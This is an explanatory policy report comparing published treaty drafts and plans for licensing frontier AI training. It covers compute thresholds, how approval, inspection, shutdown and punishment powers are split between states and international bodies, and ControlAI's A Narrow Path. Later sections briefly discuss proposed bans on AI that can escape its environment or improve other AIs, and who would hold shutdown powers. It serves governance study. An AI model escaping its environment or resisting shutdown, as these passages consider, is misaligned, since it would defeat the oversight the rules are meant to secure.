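# Who licenses frontier AI: how published treaty drafts divide approval between states and an international body

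## What a frontier AI license is, and which drafts propose one

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, mostly those trained with the most computing power. In a training run, thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers, sometimes for months, and the company learns what the model can do only once the run is well under way. A frontier AI license is official permission that the company must legally obtain before starting the run. Some proposals also require a license to host a model on data-center hardware or deploy it to users.

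Since 2023, campaign groups, research institutes and academics have published treaty drafts and policy plans under which somebody could refuse permission for a training run. The plans differ on whether that would be a national regulator with authority over its own state's territory, an international body that states set up by treaty, or both. Under the strictest plans, nobody could get a license for the largest runs, because only a single laboratory run jointly by several states would carry them out.

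### What an applicant would have to do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require a state to report any planned training run above a certain size to an international body before the run begins. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The state hands over the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and gives the body's staff supervised access to the training data. Inspectors check the material, can demand changes, and either approve the run in writing or withhold approval. During training, the body may ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and may order a pause if the model shows worrying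 abilities. The paper uses the term "approval" where others use "license", but in either case a run without it breaks the rules.

Permission can apply to a single training run or to a developer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds approval before training in four of them, but licensing of developers or users in only two. The difference matters to a company because a developer license could cover many runs, while approval of one run ends with that run.

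Proposals also differ in how many licenses they require. Lawfare's article on frontier AI licensing describes one possible system in which a company needs a single license before development begins and must meet conditions through deployment to keep it. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes three tiers for the United States, one of which is a license for training. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes a license that covers a set amount of training, after which the developer needs new permission. An authority can also switch the model off by withholding a recurring signal that the model needs to keep running.

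The drafts differ on whether silence from the international body counts as approval. Under Article IV of an earlier treaty draft, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), thirty days without an answer count as approval unless the body gives notice that it needs longer. The later text by Scher and colleagues replaces that rule with a requirement for the inspectors' written consent.

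### Why computation is the trigger

Most drafts decide which training runs need a license by how much computation they use, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. The totals are so large that authors write them as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

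A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, which brings extra duties but no requirement to get approval. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A license is stricter than either because it requires approval. A moratorium threshold is stricter still, since the treaty forbids everyone it binds from training above that threshold unless it makes an exception.

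The case for a computation threshold rests partly on timing, because an official who must decide before training begins has no model to test. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the finished system's capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict these beforehand. A developer can, however, estimate the computation in advance, and an inspector can verify it afterward. Pistillo and colleagues add that computation roughly tracks performance, and that the most advanced models cost millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

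Chips are also easier to inspect than ideas, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A government that wants to know who could do a huge training run can start from a short list of factories.

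The alternatives look weaker for this purpose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) examines them in a review of proposals since 2023. The number of a model's parameters (its internal adjustable values) rises with computation but is harder to monitor. There is no standard way to measure the amount and quality of training data. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capabilities beyond those of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in its test, but concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the test may be hard to enforce. The 2024 plan for a framework convention on AI by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others uses qualitative levels of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. This avoids the weakness of a numerical proxy, but someone has to judge the level in each case.

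Heim and Koessler call the compute threshold an "initial filter", and a license uses it that way. Developers must apply if a training run exceeds the threshold, and approval can then depend on evidence about that run. A moratorium relies far more on the threshold, because it prohibits every run above it without examining the evidence. A reader can therefore think compute is a good reason to review a run but doubt that it is a good enough reason to ban one. Compute may also become a less usable measure as training methods improve, which bears on who should be able to change the limits.

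The drafts set much lower compute thresholds than the laws do. Scholefield and colleagues list 10^21 FLOP for Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), 10^23 for Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, 10^24 for a plan by Robert Trager and others, and 10^25 for PauseAI. Even the same figure can represent slightly different amounts of compute, because the texts count operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues use the higher of the raw total and its 16-bit equivalent.

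### Five powers inside one word

Licensing includes five powers: setting the limit, deciding applications, inspecting, stopping a run or revoking permission, and punishing violations. A single national agency might hold nearly all of them, but a treaty can divide them between states and an international body.

The limits determine which runs need permission and which are banned. Miotti's draft sets the initial limits in the treaty itself and lets an agency, which member states would still have to negotiate, change them later. But it leaves each state to regulate developers between the two limits, so the limits would be set internationally while each state decides which developers may approach the upper one.

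Most people probably think of licensing as deciding applications, and the proposals give that job to different bodies. ControlAI wants independent national regulators to do it. Scher and colleagues assign it to inspectors from the United States and China, and either side can withhold consent. Trager and others propose a middle option called jurisdictional certification, in which an international body judges whether a state's licensing system meets a standard and the state decides on individual companies.

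Inspection means checking that chips are being used as their owner declared. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would have each member state order its cloud-computing providers to block training runs above a size limit, and the states would verify one another's enforcement. MIRI's draft would send foreign inspectors into the facilities that house the chips.

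The power to stop includes both halting a training run in progress and withdrawing a permission already given. It need not belong to whoever granted the permission. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development when it finds the risks unacceptable.

A state can fine a company or prosecute its managers, but an international body normally cannot, because it has no police or criminal courts of its own. Other states can put pressure on a government that tolerates violations. Scher and colleagues list diplomacy and economic sanctions first, and then allow for other means of disrupting the work.

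The split matters most when the two levels disagree. Suppose a treaty fixes the limit, a national regulator approves a run below it, and international inspectors conclude halfway through that the model is dangerous. If the inspectors can order a halt, the national approval was only provisional. If they can only write a report, the approval stands unless other governments press the regulator to reverse it. Both arrangements could be called "national licensing with international oversight", so a draft's label is a poor guide, and it is better to ask who holds each of the five powers.

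### The drafts

Some drafts are written as treaty articles, with numbered obligations that diplomats could in principle take into a negotiation. Others are plans, which describe institutions and rules and leave the legal text for later. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is a plan, and so is Aguirre's book-length essay. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which contains the thirty-day rule, is a full treaty text, though it states that its writers are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) first proposed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024, and the paper by Scholefield and colleagues develops it in detail.

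| Draft | Date | Authors | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Governance of Civilian AI | 2023 | Trager and others | Policy plan |
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | 2023 | Bilge | Treaty proposal |
| Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) | October 2023 | Hausenloy and colleagues | Policy plan |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence | November 2023 | Miotti | Treaty articles |
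| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | 2024 | Cass-Beggs and others | Policy plan |
| PauseAI Proposal | 2024 | PauseAI | Policy plan |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport | Policy plan |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | 2024; full version 2025 | Scholefield and colleagues | Policy plan with recommended treaty provisions |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 2025 | Aguirre | Policy plan |
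| Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence | 2025 | MIRI, with the book by Yudkowsky and Soares | Treaty articles |
| International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence | November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Treaty articles |

The eleven entries represent fewer than eleven independent opinions because some share contributors or an institution. Miotti contributed to three of them and Bilge to two, and two come from MIRI. When several drafts include the same measure, such as a ban above 10^24 FLOP, part of the agreement comes from this overlap.

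Two surveys from 2023 cover international AI institutions more broadly. Lewis Ho and others discuss what an international organization for AI could look like and what it might borrow from other fields. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos review models and proposals for such institutions.

No state has adopted any of these drafts, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for theirs does not exist. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 instead created a voluntary scheme in which frontier developers share models with federal evaluators, and it prohibits anyone from reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, argues that the scheme is turning into licensing anyway, because in the same month the administration applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models and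 so forced them out of public access. If that account is right, the government stopped the models without any procedure through which the company could have sought permission first. That falls well short of the licensing the drafts propose, and is arguably worse for the company. A formal American license would also be difficult to create. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis that favors requiring approval for dangerous AI, describes the administrative constraints on how agencies make rules as the largest obstacle.

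### Two training runs to try on each draft

To compare the drafts, this report applies each one to the same two hypothetical training runs. Run A uses 5×10^23 FLOP and Run B uses 5×10^25 FLOP. The same commercial company plans both, in a state that has joined the treaty but whose main rival has not. Both runs train a new general-purpose model from scratch, which matters because MIRI's drafts set a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model. Each run's FLOP count is the same under every draft's counting method.

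Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They describe both models as near the frontier in 2025. Run A is roughly an eighth of the first figure and a tenth of the second, while Run B is about twelve times the first and ten times the second. Run B is also five times the European Union's line and half of the American reporting line that Trump revoked. It is harder to compare Run B with the leading models of 2026 because, as Scher and colleagues note, confident estimates exist only for some models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training computation at the frontier was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, Run B is probably large but no longer the biggest run under way.

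Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips with a facility drawing about 10 megawatts. At half their rated speed, these chips would finish Run A in a little over a day and Run B in about four months. On 16 such chips, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, Run A would take about two years and Run B about two centuries.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the limits of the earlier texts, with monitoring above 10^22 FLOP and a ban above 10^24, so Run A would need approval and Run B would be illegal. ControlAI's training license for the United States begins at 10^25 FLOP, so the company would need one for Run B but not for Run A.

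## States license under treaty-wide limits: the draft treaties of 2023

In November 2023 Andrea Miotti published a draft called the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Akash Wasil, then his colleague at ControlAI, worked on it with him, although the revised version lists Miotti alone. The draft has fourteen articles in the style of a United Nations treaty. The Secretary-General would receive the ratifications, and the texts in six languages would be equally authentic. Its main provision would limit training computation in every member state, and the states would do almost all the work of making companies comply.

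### What the states would promise

Article II requires each state to ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the moratorium threshold, and to regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. A license is the obvious instrument for the middle band, because a regulator must know about a run before it starts to keep it below the upper limit. Scholefield and colleagues also count the draft among the proposals that require companies above a threshold to secure their systems against theft.

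The middle band begins very low, at 10^21 FLOP, which a single Nvidia H100 chip would reach in about 23 days at the half-rated speed assumed for Runs A and B. Many university groups can afford that, so Pistillo and colleagues' argument that high compute thresholds spare small developers does not apply here. A national regulator could receive many applications from developers far from the frontier. The upper limit is also strict, at about a quarter of the compute that Scher and colleagues estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1.

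In *Taking control*, a companion policy paper, Miotti and Wasil (2023) want developers to supply affirmative evidence that a system is safe, so that officials do not have to prove it dangerous. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how the system reaches its conclusions. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil concede that no developer can do this in practice and suggest broader risk assessments instead. *Taking control* also pairs the compute cap with an international laboratory, MAGIC, which the treaty text leaves out.

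Under Article XI, a state may regulate more strictly than the treaty requires. A national regulator may therefore refuse a run of 10^22 FLOP for any reason its own law allows, but it may not approve a run of 2×10^24 FLOP, however good the developer's evidence is.

Under Article V, each state would report the amount and location of its "large concentrations" of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities". The draft as first published does not define "large concentrations", though MIRI's later texts give a number. The treaty does not itself create an authority to receive the reports. The states would also agree to negotiate inspection later.

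Until they do, the reports would leave out the most important fact, what the chips are doing. The 10,000-chip cluster assumed for Runs A and B would reach the 10^24 limit in about 2.3 days. The declaration would list the number of chips and their location, so a foreign government would read the same thing whether the cluster stopped at the limit or went on to finish Run B. To tell a lawful run from an unlawful one, somebody has to check how long the chips worked on one model.

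Article VI then commits the states to negotiate an international organization for monitoring, enforcement and research. Scholefield and colleagues list the draft among treaties that "establish international institutions". That is the draft's aim, but the article only obliges states to negotiate, and negotiations can fail. Until the organization exists, the states can revise the thresholds themselves under Article III.

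Two of the remaining articles partly make up for the lack of inspectors. Article IV requires states to prepare and test emergency response plans. Article VIII covers channels for communicating dangers and protections for whistleblowers. With no foreign staff inside the data centers, a company's own employees may be the only people who can report that a declared 10^23 run has gone on for ten times as long as it should. Whether they would dare to report it depends on national law, because a national court would have to protect them.

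If one state accuses another of licensing a forbidden run, Article XII of Miotti's draft requires them to consult and settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites, has a nearly identical clause, but it also mentions recourse to the convention's own organs. Miotti's draft has no such organs.

### Who decides on the first day

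When the treaty enters into force, its limits are the ones the negotiating states jointly set in the text. The national regulator holds the other four powers, from deciding applications to punishing violations.

No international official yet exists to grant or refuse approval. A company whose application fails can appeal no further than its own country's courts. A foreign government can object to an approved run it considers reckless, but it will struggle to name a broken rule as long as the run stays under 10^24 FLOP and the licensing state has some form of regulation. This is true whether the regulator asked for a two-page form or a year of testing.

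Licensing by states might not change much once the agency exists. The heading of Article VI lists the agency's functions as monitoring, enforcement and research, not licensing. States could agree to add licensing in the negotiations. But a state that signs the 2023 text commits to national licensing, while an international inspectorate remains a hope.

### The earlier blueprint

Miotti's draft cites the slightly older Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) as a source. TAISC's lead author, Tolga Bilge, was then a mathematics master's student in Bergen and a superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. He was also leading an open letter calling for such a treaty. The letter's press release, PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), appeared two days before the first global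 AI safety summit and describes TAISC as a "first attempt" at a concrete blueprint. The letter's signatories included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who had briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

Miotti's treaty only promises talks, whereas TAISC creates institutions. According to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, it establishes an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Only the laboratory may develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and it would also research safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). No one, including the laboratory, may develop models above 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

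It is less clear what the commission could do to a particular company. The open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, asks for a commission "responsible for monitoring treaty compliance", and the press release likens it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. The letter is separate from TAISC, but Bilge led both, so TAISC's commission probably has a similar job, which would give an international body the power of inspection. Neither the letter nor the review by Scholefield and colleagues specifies who would decide on a commercial run below 10^23 FLOP, who could halt one, or who would punish a violation. Governments most likely keep those powers, since a commission that monitors compliance mainly checks whether governments are carrying out their own duties. That is an inference from the commission's description, and TAISC's division of powers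 is certain only for the thresholds and the laboratory.

The two drafts treat the example company very differently.

| | Miotti's treaty | TAISC |
|---|---|---|
| Run A (5×10^23 FLOP) | The national regulator decides | Forbidden to the company; open to the joint laboratory |
| Run B (5×10^25 FLOP) | Forbidden | Forbidden to everyone, including the joint laboratory |

Both drafts prohibit Run B, which is fifty times Miotti's limit and twice TAISC's highest. Run A uses half the computation Miotti's treaty permits, and one national agency can approve it without asking anyone abroad. Under TAISC, Run A is five times the limit for companies, so the national regulator cannot approve it. TAISC's limit for companies is thus ten times lower than Miotti's, but its joint laboratory could train models with 25 times the computation Miotti's treaty allows.

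### The case for leaving approval to states

The best argument for Miotti's arrangement is that the ban does not have to wait for the agency. Article XIII brings the treaty into force sixty days after the second ratification. The CWC needed 65 ratifications and took more than four years to enter into force, from January 1993 to April 1997. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the other weapons treaty that the draft cites, needed ratification by its three depositary governments and forty other states. Bargaining between rivals can take even longer. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's earlier draft, notes that the START nuclear arms treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent negotiation.

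Negotiating an international AI agency would raise the questions that usually stall such talks, including who pays, who appoints the staff, and which buildings foreigners may enter. Miotti's treaty lets the ban and the national rules operate during the talks, and states remain bound even if the talks collapse. A treaty that required international approval for every training run would have no working procedure until the agency was operating.

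Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), doubt that a single global agency will emerge and expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions. That favors a treaty that can function without an agency. It also counts against Miotti's proposal, because a worldwide ban at 10^24 FLOP is much more ambitious than the nonbinding agreements and declarations that, according to Scholefield and colleagues, Klein and Patrick consider realistic in the near term.

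Secrecy is another reason for states to make licensing decisions themselves. A serious review of a training run may require access to the model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces) and to test results concerning weapons or cyberattacks. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would reserve such tests for public auditors with security clearances. They also cite a warning that government AI safety institutes may be able to run them only on models developed in their own country. A government that would not show its leading company's weights to foreign inspectors might accept inspection by a national agency that reports only to it. And if the regulated band really begins at the amount of computing one chip can do in three weeks, only national administrations are likely to have enough staff to handle the applications.

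States also already have police, courts and regulated industries. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, proposed in 2023 that American cloud-computing providers identify their customers and report high-risk ones to the government, as banks do. A country could pass such a rule without waiting for a treaty, and a licensing agency could use it to find undeclared training runs.

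Existing law provides only part of what states would need. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times higher than the one in Miotti's ban, so European regulators would already have an office and a procedure but would have to forbid training runs that the AI Act now permits. The United States would first have to create a licensing authority. Acting quickly at the international level would only move the delay to national legislatures. Until a member state had a regulator, the middle band would have no rules there, because no other body has the power to make them.

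A lack of tools justifies only part of the delay in inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international compute proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough for governance, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how much computation a run used. If those tools were not ready in 2026, a treaty written in 2023 could hardly have specified them. But inspectors can visit a data center and read its logs without any new chip, and Scholefield and colleagues rank on-site inspection as more feasible than hardware-based methods, so states could have agreed to visits in the first text.

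### How far the weapons treaties support it

The NPT and the CWC are precedents for national licensing. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection, but national regulators, rather than the IAEA, license their power reactors, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does in the United States. The CWC is even closer to Miotti's scheme. It lets a member state make the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine or protection, in facilities that the state itself approves, with a ceiling of one tonne for the whole country. This combination of a treaty-wide limit and national approval has been international law since 1997.

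The NPT and the CWC, however, both came with an inspectorate. The notes to *Article III* of the MIRI draft, on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, point out that the IAEA dates from 1957, more than a decade before the NPT, so the treaty could give inspection work to an existing body. States still had to conclude individual inspection agreements with the IAEA afterward, which gives some support to Miotti's plan to negotiate inspection later, but the agency was already there to negotiate with. No such body existed for chemical weapons, so the CWC created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in its own text. The notes conclude that an AI treaty has to do the same. TAISC does so with its commission, while Miotti's treaty copies the national half of both precedents and leaves the international half to later negotiation.

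The Biological Weapons Convention is a less comfortable precedent. It entered into force in 1975 with a ban but no inspectorate. In the PR Newswire release, Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who signed the open letter, grouped it with the other two as a treaty with "enforceable and verifiable" rules. That description is generous, because the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, ran a large secret weapons program for years after joining. Negotiators later spent six years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. States had accepted the ban first and left verification for later, and Miotti proposes the same order.

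AI training is easier to detect than a germ laboratory, and this is the best reply Miotti's side has. A cluster big enough for Run B draws about as much power as a small town, and Scholefield and colleagues list satellite and infrared imaging, energy monitoring and customs data as ways to find one. These methods can locate data centers, but they are much less useful for establishing whether the chips inside spent two days or four months on a model. Under Miotti's treaty, a national regulator may license the shorter run but must forbid the longer one.

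## A Narrow Path: national licenses first, international institutions second

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, eleven months after Miotti's treaty draft. Wood's (2024) webinar report, *The Narrow Path*, names Miotti as the plan's lead author. His treaty required states to regulate AI systems below the level it banned, but did not work out how. *A Narrow Path* starts with that national regulation, and ControlAI's later briefs for lawmakers describe the agency, its licenses and the grounds on which it could shut a model down.

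### Three phases

*A Narrow Path* assumes that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and looks for a response that would solve the problem for at least twenty years. It calls for governments to coordinate that response, citing dangers in one country imposing it on the others.

Phase 0, "Safety", consists of laws, policies and new institutions that countries should adopt immediately. *A Narrow Path* expects that these measures, if governments carry them out correctly, would keep anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that the controls survive rivalry between states and secret development by governments or private groups. Phase 2, "Flourishing", is a research program in which scientists would learn to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, with the aim of eventually building transformative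 AI (systems powerful enough to remake the economy) under human control.

"National first" is a slight simplification, because Phase 0 includes an international treaty alongside national agencies and oversight inside companies. But the licenses are national, and the international institutions meant to keep the controls from collapsing come only in Phase 1.

Phase 0 sets four conditions. The first three prohibit building AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of the environment they run in, and "unbounded" AIs, whose behavior nobody can predict and limit in advance. The fourth caps general intelligence, so that no system becomes superhuman at general tasks. Licenses for models above a certain size mainly support this cap.

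### The regulator and its three licenses

The summary published with *A Narrow Path* gives no compute figures. They appear in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief with American and British versions and a general one for any country. All three versions propose that legislatures turn existing AI safety institutes into regulators with legal powers. The United Kingdom and the United States opened such institutes in 2023 to study advanced models.

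The British institute would become a regulator under the science ministry. In the British version, ControlAI points out that the government had already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. The American institute would need more restructuring. ControlAI would move it out of the Commerce Department and put it under a panel of commissioners, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The President would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. Their terms would be staggered, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of seats. Fees from the regulated companies could fund the agency, on the model of the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI would also accept placing the institute in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security departments. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies because legal limits on their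 dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

Developments in the US have been unfavorable to ControlAI's proposal. In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A few months earlier, President Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has a structure similar to the one ControlAI proposes. Staggered terms and party balance protect a regulator only if the President cannot remove its commissioners at will.

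The regulator would issue three kinds of license.

A Narrow Path would require developers to get a license before training any model above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting down a system whose risks become unacceptable. In the general and British versions, the plan must match what companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, so the license would make those voluntary promises mandatory. The wording does not specify whether a developer applies once or separately for each model.

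A Narrow Path would require a compute license for cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s. Licensees would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities.

An application license covers products that other developers build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless the product makes the model significantly more capable. In the American version, the applicant must also declare the purpose and sector. ControlAI's reason is that a company could otherwise build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval only for one narrow use of it.

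Besides the compute thresholds, the regulator's mandate mentions "general intelligence benchmarks", but the briefs do not name any. Until someone chooses them, the regulator can apply only the FLOP thresholds.

### How far down the compute license reaches

Under A Narrow Path, some data centers would need a license even though they are too slow to train a model that requires one in the time a commercial developer would tolerate. A cluster that sustained 10^17 FLOP/s, the speed at which the compute license begins, would need 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, to perform the 10^25 operations at which a model requires a license. Finishing the run in 100 days would require about 1.2×10^18 FLOP/s, almost twelve times that speed.

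About a hundred Nvidia H100s are enough to reach the line of 10^17 FLOP/s, since each has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Together they would draw roughly 100 kilowatts. The briefs do not specify whether the line refers to rated speed or to the speed a cluster achieves. If it is rated speed, a hundred H100s running at half that speed would take more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Fewer of the newer chips are needed, and a single 72-chip rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation exceeds the line.

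There are decent reasons to set the line at 10^17 FLOP/s. A low line makes it much harder for a developer to split one large run among several operators. If the compute license began at 10^18 FLOP/s, an unlicensed operator with a thousand H100s at half speed could reach 10^25 FLOP in under eight months. At 10^17, a developer would need to link a dozen or more unlicensed clusters, each working at full speed, to reach that total in 100 days. The low line also leaves a margin for better training methods, which let a company get the same model from less computation. And the regulator is supposed to enforce its bans on dangerous capabilities against models of any size, which it can hardly do without knowing where the medium-sized clusters are.

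The drawback of the compute license is that many institutions would need one. It depends on what the hardware could do, so it applies equally to a university that simulates proteins and a bank that runs a chatbot for its customers. ControlAI's training threshold is probably high enough to exclude such institutions. The burden on them would depend on the duties attached to the compute license. Tracking a hundred chips and knowing who uses them is a modest task for a university, far lighter than a safety review. A regulator could run this license almost as a register, though ControlAI does not describe it that way.

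### The four prohibitions

The briefs turn the four conditions of Phase 0 into prohibitions that apply both above and below the licensing thresholds. The prohibitions therefore also bind developers of small models, who don't have to apply for a license.

The ban on superintelligence, which says that AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, is the simplest to state but the hardest to apply before training, when nobody can confidently predict what the system will be able to do. Miotti discussed that difficulty in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the plan. In practice, the regulator would have to infer the danger from the system's size and from tests of earlier models.

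The ban on unbounded AI requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause a specified harm. ControlAI writes that a safety case has to show why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern", and that nobody should develop or deploy the system without one. As printed, the American version would allow development only where a developer cannot make a safety case, which is plainly a mistake.

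Taken literally, the safety-case rule is far stricter than the training license. A license applicant needs a plan for managing risks, which any competent company can write. A safety case needs a convincing argument that an untrained model will never use a dangerous ability. That is much harder, and Miotti and Wasil conceded in 2023 that no developer could show it understood how its systems reach their conclusions. A regulator that enforced the rule to the letter might have to refuse every frontier run, while one that accepted a good risk plan as a safety case could approve nearly all of them. The briefs do not specify how strictly to apply the rule, and I don't see another choice in the scheme that matters as much to an applicant.

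The ban on "environmental breakout" covers an AI escaping the environment it is meant to run in and accessing outside computers or networks. The company's permission is no defense if the regulator judges the access unsafe. Under the general text, an AI must not *be able* to escape, so a regulator could act on a laboratory test in which a model showed that ability. The American text bans only the escape itself, so on a strict reading the regulator would have to wait until a model had got out.

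The ban on AIs improving AIs has drawn the most criticism. One reader of the summary argued that it would address few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The plan's authors replied that they had narrowed the rule to "found systems", their term for AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimization rather than code that people write by hand. Most software would then be untouched. But another reader pointed out that this definition covers ChatGPT, whose weights come from optimization, and nearly every AI product that people now find useful.

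The criticism seems right about the definition, but the rule's reach also depends on what counts as "improving". For example, it is unclear whether a chatbot that helps an engineer find an error in its successor's training software has improved another AI. The briefs keep the ban and add that it applies "particularly" to systems that humans did not write directly, which does not resolve this. A regulator would need to draw a line between ordinary programming help and automated AI research, and companies would fight over where it falls.

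### Who could stop a model

In the general version of the brief, a regulator can revoke the licenses of a developer that breaks a prohibition, delete its AI systems, and "even criminally pursue" it. The American and British versions leave out all three sanctions. The American version may omit criminal pursuit partly because the SEC, the model for its agency, refers criminal cases to the Justice Department, but that does not explain why the power to withdraw a license is also missing.

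In all the versions, a new board, which the briefs call the AI Safety Board or the AI Security Board, would define the thresholds and capabilities that trigger licensing, and could order the shutdown of a model or application. A scientific advisory group would assist it. In the American version, ControlAI wants experts on the board, who would hear from industry, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. ControlAI does not explain how the board relates to the commissioners who lead the same agency. If the commissioners approve a training run and the board orders it to stop, the board presumably prevails, but companies would want that written into the statute.

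Under the plan, companies would carry out shutdown orders themselves. One reader worried that compute providers and developers would be slow to use a kill switch, because shutting down a model costs them money, and asked why the regulator should not hold the switch. The same reader concluded that the plan treats shutdown by companies as a stopgap until chips contain built-in controls. That would fit with 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that such tools were immature. For some years, then, companies would obey a shutdown order for the same reason they obey most legal orders, which is that the penalty for disobeying is worse. This makes the missing sanctions in the American and British versions a real gap.

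In Phase 0, all five licensing powers are held within one country. The board sets the limits and can stop a model, the regulator decides applications and supervises, license holders do much of the daily tracking, and national courts punish violations. None of this requires the consent of a foreign government or international official.

### GUARD and the international phase

The next government can repeal a national law, and a state that sees a neighbor loosening its limits will be tempted to follow. The Phase 1 institutions exist to prevent that. The most distinctive is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a joint laboratory.

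Readers took GUARD to be a monopoly. One described the plan's core as a variant of a Manhattan Project for intelligence, with more attention to international stability and "a ban on competitors". Another suggested that industry might accept the plan more easily if GUARD could sell shares and access to its models, as companies do. That reader thought this would also make GUARD more productive and so shorten a dangerous arms race. But GUARD's purpose includes restraint, which investors would have an interest in reducing.

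A forerunner of GUARD is MAGIC, a single international facility that Hausenloy, Miotti and colleagues proposed in 2023, with national oversight for smaller training runs. In its summary, *A Narrow Path* describes the purposes of the Phase 1 institutions but does not allocate the five powers among them or give a FLOP figure for the work reserved for GUARD. Some of the allocation still follows from the design.

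The upper limit has to move to the international level. A laboratory can have an exclusive right above that limit only if the limit is the same everywhere. If each national board set its own, a company would take its largest training run to the country with the highest one. National agencies can still decide applications below the limit, and probably do, because Phase 0 will already have given them the staff and procedures for it, and Phase 1 is meant to keep those measures from collapsing. Countries also remain responsible for punishing companies, because there is no international police force.

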